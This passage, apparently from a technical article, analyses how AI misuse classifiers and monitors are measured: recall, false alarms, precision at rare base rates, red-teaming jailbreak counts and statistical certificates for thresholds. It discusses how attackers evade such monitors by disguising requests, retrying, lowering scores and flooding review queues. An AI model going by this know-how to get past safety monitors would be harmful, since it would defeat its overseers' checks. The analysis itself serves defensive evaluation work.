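| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts cases that the monitor catches in either the prompt or the response, the prompt and response checks tend to miss the same cases. If their misses were independent, overall recall would be about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as responses adds less than one percentage point to recall.

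The test set contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production, conversations that OpenAI's investigators found, and synthetic examples. Recall in deployment could be higher than on this set, because much real misuse may be easier to recognise, or lower, because investigators cannot contribute cases that nobody has noticed.

OpenAI's results for the monitor do not include an FPR, a flag rate or precision. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a recall of 80.6% would give a precision of 0.8% with an FPR of 0.1%, or 45% with an FPR of 0.001%. Despite having the same recall, these two classifiers would affect harmless users and reviewers very differently.

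OpenAI also writes that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and can cause friction for harmless users. A tenfold rise in blocks could come from better discrimination, a lower threshold or a wider policy. In the running example, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.20 would produce ten times as many flags. Recall would rise from 46% to 79%, but precision would fall from 32% to 5%.

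Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI estimates how common some kinds of unsafe output will be. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final response to each and labelled the results automatically. It estimates, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would violate its harassment policy. These estimates don't measure how often people request such content, and OpenAI acknowledges that automatic labels are imprecise for rare behaviour. A developer could run its misuse classifiers on conversations replayed this way to estimate their flag rate before release.

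### Google's published thresholds and test results

Google DeepMind has published more detail about how it weighs errors. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their cyber probe by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, which contained ordinary prompts and short attacks:

50 × FPR on ordinary prompts + 5 × share of attacks missed.

At first sight, these weights treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss. But they apply to rates, and there are far more harmless prompts than attacks. The expected cost per exchange is (1 − base rate) × FPR × the cost of a false alarm, plus base rate × miss rate × the cost of a miss. Matching the two expressions gives

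cost of a miss/cost of a false alarm = (5/50) × (1 − base rate)/base rate.

The same weights imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if the base rate of attacks is 1 in 1,000, and about 10,000 times as bad if it is 1 in 100,000.

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. The test sets differ from the validation data.

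| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

For short prompts, the probe's recall of 91.4% and FPR of 0.7% give a likelihood ratio of about 130. If all harmless traffic were ordinary short prompts, its precision would be 12% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.1% at 1 in 100,000. Such a probe is more useful as the first stage of a cascade than as the sole basis for refusing requests.

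The comparison also depends on who uses the service. The probe raises more than twice as many false alarms as the judge on ordinary short prompts, but about half as many on short security questions that resemble attacks. The judge might therefore raise fewer false alarms in a general chatbot, and the probe fewer in a service for security professionals. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but the false-alarm figures come from tests of research versions and are not live error rates.

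### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Developers accept some false alarms deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers, like its biology classifier, block a safety margin of probably harmless requests, and that the company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier will usually reach only the probably harmless requests in the margin.

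Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not report the size of that increase.

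The 99% figure is recall for a single technique, and Anthropic does not think what that technique unlocked is very dangerous. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the new classifier's improvement is mostly in blocking requests inside the safety margin.

In a later post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing. It allows many low-risk dual uses but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. It does not intend to block benign uses, such as debugging, and says any blocks there are likely false positives.

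Suppose that of 100 flags, 5 are for prohibited uses, 25 for high-risk dual uses, 40 for low-risk dual uses and 30 for benign uses. Precision is 5% if only prohibited uses count as misuse, 30% if high-risk dual uses count too, and 70% if all dual uses count. High-risk dual uses include security testing that professionals do on a client's network with permission.

In announcing a retrained biology classifier for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had also accepted many false positives from the original because misuse could be catastrophic. The retrained version produced 85% fewer fallbacks in the company's tests. If it still catches everything the new rules cover, the original classifier's precision in those tests was at most 15% under those rules. The true figure was probably lower, since Anthropic expects some false positives to remain.

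### Biological research that the classifiers allowed

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help with either medicine or weapons. In one, the biology classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. In another, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says that the classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked this work, and that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

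The bird-flu case shows how a classifier can change the base rate of the misuse it detects. If people whose requests are blocked move to a weaker model, misuse becomes rarer on the stronger model, and the classifier's precision there may fall even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. The developer has to count misuse across all its models to see whether the total has gone down.

The classifiers did not stop the work in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The classifier let it through because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. The other two were the studies of venoms and toxins that the classifier mostly allowed by design.

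These cases cannot be used to calculate recall, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. A search by institution can find work that the classifier missed, but someone still has to decide which of the 35 efforts count as misuse.

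Anthropic has widened its restrictions as its models have become more capable. It judged that models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, so their safeguards mainly kept novices away from known weapons. It can't rule out such help from current models, so Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use biology.

How widening a classifier affects its error rates depends on whether the definition of misuse widens too. Suppose a hypothetical service handles a million exchanges, including 10 requests for help with known weapons and 990 requests from professional dual-use research. A narrow classifier flags 8 of the weapons requests, 90 of the research requests and 102 ordinary questions. A wide classifier flags 9 of the weapons requests, 890 of the research requests and 1,101 ordinary questions.

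| | Narrow classifier | Wide classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per million | 200 | 2,000 |
| Recall, counting only weapons requests | 80% | 90% |
| Precision, counting only weapons requests | 4% | 0.45% |
| Recall, counting dual-use research too | 10% | 90% |
| Precision, counting dual-use research too | 49% | 45% |

Under the wider definition, the change looks very successful, with recall nine times as high and precision almost the same. Under the narrower one, the service catches one more weapons request but raises about 1,800 more false alarms. Both calculations use the same flags. A developer that changes its classifier and its definition together should therefore publish results under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can tell how much of the change in precision comes from relabelling.

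Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields, a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. The company wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. If verification works, misuse should be rarer among them, so operators can justify a higher threshold for them under the cost rule.

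### Human review of flags

Human reviewers can consider evidence that is not in a classifier's input. When an account reaches a set level of biological or cyber risk, OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every exchange, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Investigating one correct flag can thus uncover misuse far beyond the exchange that triggered it, and precision does not measure this benefit.

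The chikungunya platform sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention, which does not store conversations. Real-time classifiers can still screen such traffic, but reviewers cannot read it later, so precision estimates based on their labels exclude it. This gap is serious if people who want to hide their work prefer such services.

Even a full investigation may leave the correct label uncertain. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate or harmful purpose. The company erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. Reviewers who follow that rule will count doubtful cases as misuse, which raises the classifier's measured precision.

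Rarity also affects reviewers. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Reading flagged conversations is a different task, but reviewers face a similar problem if nearly everything in the queue is harmless. They may come to expect false alarms and require stronger evidence before they call anything misuse.

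A service with a million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 daily flags. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, at most 10 of them are real. If reviewers recognise 7 of those 10 and wrongly label 2% of the harmless flags as misuse, they will report about 17 cases, of which 10 are mistakes. Precision calculated from their labels would be 3.4% instead of the true 2%, and if the operator banned an account for each reported case, most of the bans would be wrong. Rechecking the 17 reported cases could catch many of the mistakes, but it would not recover the 3 real cases that the reviewers dismissed.

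To find out how often reviewers dismiss real cases, an operator can mix exchanges with known labels into the queue without telling the reviewers which ones. Reviewers then also see misuse more often, which may make them less likely to miss it. The operator must exclude the added exchanges when calculating precision. The added exchanges also need to resemble the misuse that reviewers find hard to recognise, because blunt requests for weapons would make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

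## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

Someone who misuses an AI model can see that the service refused a request and send a different one. The distribution of misuse scores then depends on the threshold, so the operator can't use an old ROC curve to predict recall at a new threshold. Signal detection theory treats that distribution as fixed, which suits radar because lowering the threshold doesn't weaken an echo.

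Recall measured on past attacks is the share of those attacks that the classifier flags. If attackers drop the methods that fail and keep the ones that work, recall on the old test set can stay at 95% while recall on current attacks falls sharply. Adding newly discovered attacks to the test set only partly solves this, because operators tend to discover the attacks that their classifiers flagged. Adaptation affects the FPR less, since few harmless users change how they write to suit a classifier. Evaluations rarely include attackers who adapt. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of agent monitors and found only one that did.

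### Who moves last

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. The designer first builds a filter that doesn't account for attempts to fool it. The spammer, who knows exactly how the filter works, finds the easiest set of changes that would get each message through and makes them if delivery is worth the effort. The designer, who knows how much effort each change takes and how the spammer chooses among them, then adjusts the filter. Legitimate senders don't change how they write, so only the distribution of spam changes.

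In one experiment, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. Once the spammer could make up to 20 small changes to each message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for these changes missed 93. To classify a message, this filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It raised no false alarms on 2,412 legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter raised two. A message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

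The recovery was so complete because the designer moved last and knew the spammer's method. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides continue playing, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels in the case they tested.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) has the designer move first by publishing a classifier. The people it judges then decide whether to alter their inputs. In the opening example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, which works until parents buy books they don't read to get their children admitted. The designer knows what each change costs and tries to classify people by their original inputs. Acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so a rejected person will make changes costing up to 2 to be accepted.

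The solution is simple when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of changing an input is the new input's value minus the old one's, or zero if that is negative. The best classifier is a threshold on this value. Everyone less than 2 below the threshold will change their input to reach it, so the designer finds the best threshold for the original inputs and publishes one that is 2 higher. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled examples, this method comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. With arbitrary costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

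For a misuse classifier, acceptance means scoring below the threshold, so the operator should lower the threshold by as much as attackers are willing to lower their scores. In the running example, where d' is 3, suppose that attackers are willing to lower a score by up to 1 point and harmless users change nothing.

| Stage | Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 3.09 | 46% | 0.10% |
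| Attackers adapt | 3.09 | 14% | 0.10% |
| The operator lowers the threshold slightly | 3.00 | 50% | 0.13% |
| Attackers adapt again | 3.00 | 16% | 0.13% |
| The operator lowers the threshold by a full point, and attackers adapt | 2.09 | 46% | 1.8% |

After attackers first adapt, about a third of all misuse scores just below the threshold of 3.09. The operator can catch it with almost no extra false alarms by lowering the threshold slightly, much as the designer did in Dalvi's experiment, but the gain disappears when attackers notice. The last row applies Hardt's solution. Recall holds because the attackers have already made their best response, but false alarms are 18 times as common as at the start. In Hardt's model, harmless people also alter their inputs, which would bring the FPR back to 0.10%. Few people with an innocent question will rewrite it in advance, so the higher figure is more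 realistic for an AI service.

### What it costs to disguise a request

How far attackers can move their scores depends on what they lose by doing so. In an experiment on spam reviews, Hardt and colleagues measured this loss as the harm to the spammer's business. Removing the contact details from an advertisement defeats its purpose, but the spammer loses almost nothing by changing its length. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when attackers altered their inputs only slightly and the assumed losses were partly wrong.

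Disguising a request to a language model can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. They don't find this very reassuring, because such a large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

A designer should give no weight to a feature that attackers can change with no downside, however well it separates past attacks from harmless traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues altered one surface feature that attackers control, recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033 for the version of their detector that used tool counts. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still succeed.

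### Should the operator keep the threshold secret?

Keeping a classifier's rule secret makes it harder for attackers to adapt precisely, but Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Every refusal gives an attacker some information about the rule.

Operators have options between secrecy and full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a designer who truthfully reveals that the classifier is one of several candidates without saying which. In one example, naming two candidates gives the designer a payoff of 1, compared with 2/3 for revealing the actual classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies an attacker and a defender who both randomize among strategies. The defender needs to consider only threshold rules, but in most cases should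 choose the threshold at random instead of fixing it. Attackers then can't aim just below a known threshold, but two users who send the same harmless question may be treated differently.

Announcing a strategy can also help deter misuse. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models of arms control and auditing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. In some of these, the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. If the commitment is credible, it may deter a violation that a secret inspection would only have a chance of detecting. An operator could publish its rules for banning accounts while keeping the classifier's scores private.

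Adaptation also makes it harder to choose a threshold from logs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer sees only the altered inputs in each round, never the originals. An operator with such logs could find the threshold that would have worked best on them, but attackers would have sent different inputs under a different threshold. Chen, Liu and Podimata prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) that doing well on the recorded inputs can conflict with doing well once people's responses are counted. In the worst cases, a method that nearly matches the best fixed rule on one of these measures does much worse than the best fixed rule on the other.

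### Ten thousand attempts

Even a classifier with very high recall may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.01% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts passes is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The chance is 9.5% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for about 46,000.

Attempts are unlikely to be independent, so assuming that they are could overstate or understate attackers' chances of success. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, repeating a rejected request 10,000 times won't help. Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in 100 has a method that works 1% of the time and the other 99 have no chance, the average chance per attempt is still 0.01%, but only about 1% of attackers succeed within 10,000 attempts. On the other hand, attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be more likely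 to succeed. Once someone publishes a method that works, other people may succeed on their first attempt.

Operators can make repeated attempts harder by counting flags per account. If they ban an account at its tenth flag, an attacker gets about ten attempts per account and needs around 1,000 accounts for the same 63% chance. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account but only one day on 100 accounts. Both measures therefore depend on how hard it is to open new accounts. Counting flags per account also helps when a harmful project needs several answers. At 46% recall, the chance that ten harmful exchanges all go unflagged is about 0.2%, if the outcomes are independent.

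Harmless users also accumulate flags. With an FPR of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so banning people at the first flag would remove most heavy users. If flags are independent, banning at the tenth flag would almost never affect such a user. But a researcher whose harmless questions each have a 1% chance of being flagged would have a 54% chance of reaching ten flags over the same number of requests.

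### When the threshold changes the base rate

Blocking a request can increase or decrease misuse attempts, depending on what the person does next. Suppose the operator lowers the example classifier's threshold to 2.33, where recall is 75% and the FPR is 1%. Also suppose the service receives 999,000 harmless exchanges, and 1,000 people each want one harmful answer.

| Response to the lower threshold | Harmful attempts | Correct flags | Precision | Harmful answers |
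|---|---|---|---|---|
| People give up after a block | 1,000 | 750 | 7% | 250 |
| People retry until an attempt passes | 4,000 | 3,000 | 23% | 1,000 |
| Half go elsewhere, and the rest give up after a block | 500 | 375 | 3.6% | 125 |

Recall per attempt is 75% in every row. Precision is highest when people retry until they succeed, which is also when the classifier prevents nothing. It is lowest when half of them leave, although the service then gives the fewest harmful answers. People who leave may still get an answer from a competitor, which the operator's logs would not show. To find out whether a stricter threshold works, an operator should therefore count the people who eventually get a harmful answer as well as the blocked attempts.

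Attackers can deliberately trigger false alarms to make real misuse harder for reviewers to find. Suppose a team can check 1,000 flags a day and normally receives about that many, five of them real. An attacker then adds 4,000 false alarms in a day. If the reviewers choose flags at random, they will check a fifth of the queue and find one real case on average. If the operator raises the threshold until the flag rate returns to normal, recall will also fall. Grouping flags by account limits the damage when the false alarms come from only a few accounts, and automatic blocking continues however long the queue gets.

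### What the red-teaming counts show

The most direct way to measure performance against attackers who adapt is to pay people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues offered red-teamers up to $35,000 and gave them eight questions about weapons. They used an automated grading scheme to compare the answers each attack obtained with an unprotected model's, and counted the attack as a serious vulnerability if more than five of its answers were at least half as detailed.

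The table gives their counts for four systems, with 95% Poisson intervals calculated from them. A Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events occur at a constant rate. Each interval contains every rate at which a count at least as low as the observed one and a count at least as high would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For a count of one vulnerability, the interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing both limits by the number of queries gives the interval for the rate per query.

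| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

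The final system has the lowest measured rate, but all four intervals overlap between 1.00 and 2.05. If the oldest and final systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The corresponding probability is about 4.5%, but it is less convincing because it combines different systems after the results were known. If red-teamers kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would need to send about 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as they did, for the final system's interval to lie entirely below the oldest system's.

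These intervals understate the uncertainty. One skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities, so the events are not independent. The campaigns also tested systems that protected different models, and for the last two campaigns Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the grading criteria and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. To exclude people who were using the programme for something else, they counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The number of queries therefore depends partly on the classifier under test.

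Cunningham and colleagues use this rate as their main measure, but they also counted universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Red-teamers found four against the oldest system, one against the exchange classifier and none against either cascade. Finding none against the final system is limited evidence that it is more robust, because even at the oldest system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, there would be a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000. They also report that experts outside the reward programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, which is not the final system. A reward programme can therefore miss what more determined attackers would find.

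### How operators can respond

Developers usually respond to a new attack by retraining the classifier on it. In Dalvi's repeated game, this led to a cycle in which the spammer abandoned each trick once the filter learned to detect it. The trick then disappeared from the training data, the retrained filter stopped detecting it, and the spammer went back to using it. Keeping old attacks in the training set should prevent this cycle. A fix for one attack can also weaken detection of others, as happened with MTK on some models. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because developers who rely on synthetic tests may fit their classifiers too closely to a limited set of cases.

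Several detectors are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But that figure holds at best for recorded attacks, such as those Cunningham and colleagues used to compare the errors of their probe and language models. An attacker who faces both detectors will look for inputs that both miss, so the operator has to test the combination against people trying to beat both at once.

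During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through even when the classifier itself was sound. They recommend testing the system end to end.

Rate limits, bans and identity checks can help without any change to the classifier, because they make each attempt take more effort. In the example where attackers could lower their scores by 1 point, recall at a threshold of 3.09 was 14%. If such measures limited attackers to lowering their scores by half a point, recall would rise to 28% with no increase in the FPR. Any formal bound on recall against real attackers requires assuming a limit on how far they can lower their scores, but that limit is hard to measure.

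## What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate states, with a given confidence, that an error rate stays within a bound under specified assumptions. Developers can make narrow promises of this kind, but they can't honestly promise a level of recall against every disguise attackers might invent, because nobody can list them all. The statistical methods are old and reliable, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

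### The parts of a certificate

A full certificate for the example classifier might read: "Based on a random sample from September, version 4 of the classifier, at a threshold of 3.72, flags fewer than 0.05% of harmless exchanges from business customers, with 95% confidence. This holds until the end of December if the traffic stays similar." Readers could misinterpret a certificate that omits any of these details.

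| Part | In this certificate | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | FPR per exchange | Reading it as the share of conversations flagged |
| Bound | Below 0.05% | Treating the measured rate, which may be zero, as the true rate |
| Confidence | 95% | Treating the bound as certain |
| Population | Harmless exchanges from business customers | Applying it to students or patients |
| Threshold | 3.72, on version 4 | Carrying it over to a retrained classifier |
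| Period | September to December | Relying on it after the customers have changed |

The 95% describes the procedure. A developer who issues many such certificates will be wrong about at most one in 20 of them, on average, if the assumptions hold.

Recall and the FPR suit this form because each concerns a single class, but a bound on precision also needs a bound on the base rate. If recall is at least r, the FPR at most f and the base rate at least b, then

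precision ≥ (b × r)/(b × r + (1 − b) × f).

If recall is at least 20% and the FPR is at most 0.05%, the guaranteed precision is 29% when at least 1 exchange in 1,000 is misuse, and 0.4% when at least 1 in 100,000 is. With no lower limit on the base rate, the guaranteed precision is zero. Any of the three inputs could be wrong, so if each has 95% confidence, the result has only 85% in the worst case. Reviewers can bound precision directly by labelling a random sample of flags, but that bound depends on the base rate during the period sampled.

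### How many examples a bound takes

The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For the FPR, it is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing as few flags as were observed, or fewer. If a classifier flags none of n harmless examples, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n (the "rule of three"). By the exact formula, a bound of 0.05% requires 5,990 harmless examples with no flags.

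A test that allows no flags can fail good classifiers by chance. At a threshold of 3.72, the example classifier's true FPR is 0.01%, a fifth of the bound, yet it would often fail. It would be more likely to pass a test that used a larger sample and allowed a few flags.

| Flags allowed | Harmless examples needed | Chance that the example classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
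| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 98% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting, because someone who keeps adding examples until the bound drops below 0.05% has many chances to get there by luck.

These samples need almost no labelling, because the flag rate in raw traffic is close to the FPR when misuse is rare. If an operator draws 5,990 exchanges at random from live traffic and the classifier flags none of them, nobody has to label any.

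Certifying recall takes few examples if they are a random sample of misuse. A classifier that catches all of 59 such examples has a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, and catching all of 299 is enough to certify 99% recall at the same confidence. If the example classifier caught 232 of 500 at a threshold of 3.09, the certified recall would be at least 43%. When misuse is rare, however, random sampling takes millions of labels, so developers use collections of known attacks instead. A certificate based on such a collection covers only attacks drawn the same way.

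### Thresholds from conformal prediction

The calculations above test a threshold that somebody has already chosen. Conformal prediction, which Leong used to give classifiers a way to abstain, can also produce a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to false alarms, using only harmless calibration examples. With the classifier fixed, they score n of these examples and then calculate for each new input x

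p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high as x)/(n + 1).

The classifier flags an input x if its p-value, p(x), is no larger than the false-positive budget. The p-value describes only where x ranks among harmless examples, not the probability that x is harmless.

A budget of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 calibration examples. With that many, an input that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/2,000, exactly 0.05%, so the system flags it. An input that outscores all but one has a p-value of 2/2,000, so the system does not flag it. With 1,998 examples, even an input that outscores all of them would have a p-value slightly above 0.05%, so the system would never flag anything.

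The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new harmless input were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the 2,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming first. Ties only make the rule more conservative. The guarantee does not require normally distributed scores or any assumption about what misuse looks like.

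However, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, and the operator has drawn only one. With 1,999 examples, the threshold depends entirely on the highest score. If that score happens to be low, the true FPR will be too high for as long as the threshold stays in place. The chance that the true FPR exceeds 0.05% is 0.9995^1,999, or about 37%, and one operator in 20 will have an FPR of 0.15% or more.

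An operator who wants 95% confidence in the threshold actually set can use the highest of 5,990 harmless scores, the same number that the rule of three gave. With more examples, the stronger guarantee requires a smaller increase in the threshold. With 100,000 harmless scores, the average guarantee allows a threshold just above the 50th highest, and the stronger one requires roughly the 39th.

Bista and colleagues tested the method on 39,935 public e-mails, with 2,000 harmless ones for calibration. Most of the unwanted e-mails were ordinary spam, and the rest were phishing. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, gave 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which judged the e-mails from a prompt without further training, gave only 11 and 10. When the researchers set thresholds on validation data in the usual way, aiming for an FPR of 1%, Claude's FPR on the test e-mails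 was 4.0%. The conformal threshold lowered it to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

The following table gives recall under conformal thresholds for stricter and looser budgets.

| FPR budget | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 56.4% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

A model that returns only 11 different scores allows few threshold settings, and moving the threshold by one setting can let most of the attacks through. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness gave 105 different scores and raised recall at the 1% budget to 73.2%. Breaking ties at random gave higher recall, 80.0%, but left the outcome for 17.2% of the e-mails to chance. An operator with a budget of 0.1% should count a prompted judge's distinct scores before relying on it.

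The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the calibration data and new harmless traffic are exchangeable. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on harmless Enron e-mail and tested it on harmless e-mail from another collection, SpamAssassin, where its FPR was 2.1% instead of 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the same thing happen to jailbreak detectors calibrated on tidy instructions. They call a threshold's ability to keep its FPR on new harmless traffic "calibration transfer". If the harmless traffic changes by a share ε, measured by total variation distance, the guaranteed upper limit on the FPR becomes the budget plus ε. When the budget is low, even a small change can therefore multiply the FPR. If new customers supply 1% of harmless traffic and the classifier flags everything they send, a budget of 0.05% turns into an FPR of about 1.05%, or 21 times as much.

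An operator can calibrate separately on several kinds of traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, calculating a p-value for each known source and using these p-values to test whether incoming prompts still come from any of those sources. Such a test can warn an operator that a certificate no longer applies, but it can't extend the certificate to the new traffic.

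### Choosing the threshold on the certifying data

A Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the developer chose the classifier and threshold before looking at the certifying examples. Suppose a developer instead tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 5,990 harmless exchanges, and each version's true rate of flagging such traffic is just over 0.05%. Each version has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the exchanges. If the versions make independent errors, the developer has a 64% chance of finding at least one that flags none, and will certify it.

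Adjusting a single classifier's threshold is less risky if the developer starts high and lowers it until the bound fails. This procedure can produce a false certificate only if the bound also passed at the threshold where the true FPR is exactly 0.05%, which happens at most 5% of the time. The protection disappears if the developer instead picks, say, the threshold with the lowest total cost on the same examples. A threshold that happened to raise few false alarms in the sample is then more likely to be chosen, and its bound will be too low.

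The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one dataset and certify it on another. If certification fails, though, the developer has now seen the second dataset too and needs a third to certify a new threshold.

Learn-then-Test needs less data. The developer lists the candidates before looking at the certifying data, then tests each one at a stricter level to keep the chance of any false pass within 5%. With 20 candidates, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false pass. A candidate that flags none of the harmless examples then needs about 11,980 of them to pass, up from 5,990 when there is only one candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it needs only about 19,800. The developer may then pick any candidate that passes, for any reason.

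With a fixed list of candidates, the developer can't improve one in response to its test result. A reusable holdout allows this by limiting what the developer learns from the certifying data. In the version called Guess-and-Check, the developer first estimates a candidate's error bound from training data. If the bound from the certifying data is lower, the system releases only the developer's estimate, which reveals little beyond the fact that it passed. Otherwise, the system releases a rounded figure and counts it toward a fixed limit, and the search must stop when that limit is reached.

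### Certifying a prompt

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use both methods on judges that return only "block" or "allow". These judges have no threshold to adjust, so the researchers search for a system prompt that lets through as much harmless content as possible while keeping the share of attacks missed below a set limit, with 90% confidence.

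Their first procedure writes 20 prompts from training data and applies Learn-then-Test to them. Their second, CRISP, runs for 20 rounds. In each round, it rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless inputs, then rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. It uses Guess-and-Check throughout to guard against overfitting to the attacks used for certification. In 4 of 12 settings with prompt injections, the first procedure found no prompt it could certify, while CRISP found one in all 12.

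These are CRISP's test results on BIPIA, a set of texts with and without hidden instructions.

| Limit on missed attacks | Judge | Attacks missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 2% | 42% |
| 10% | GPT-5.4 mini | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | GPT-5.4 mini | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | GPT-4o mini | 20% | 14% |
| 30% | GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 11% |

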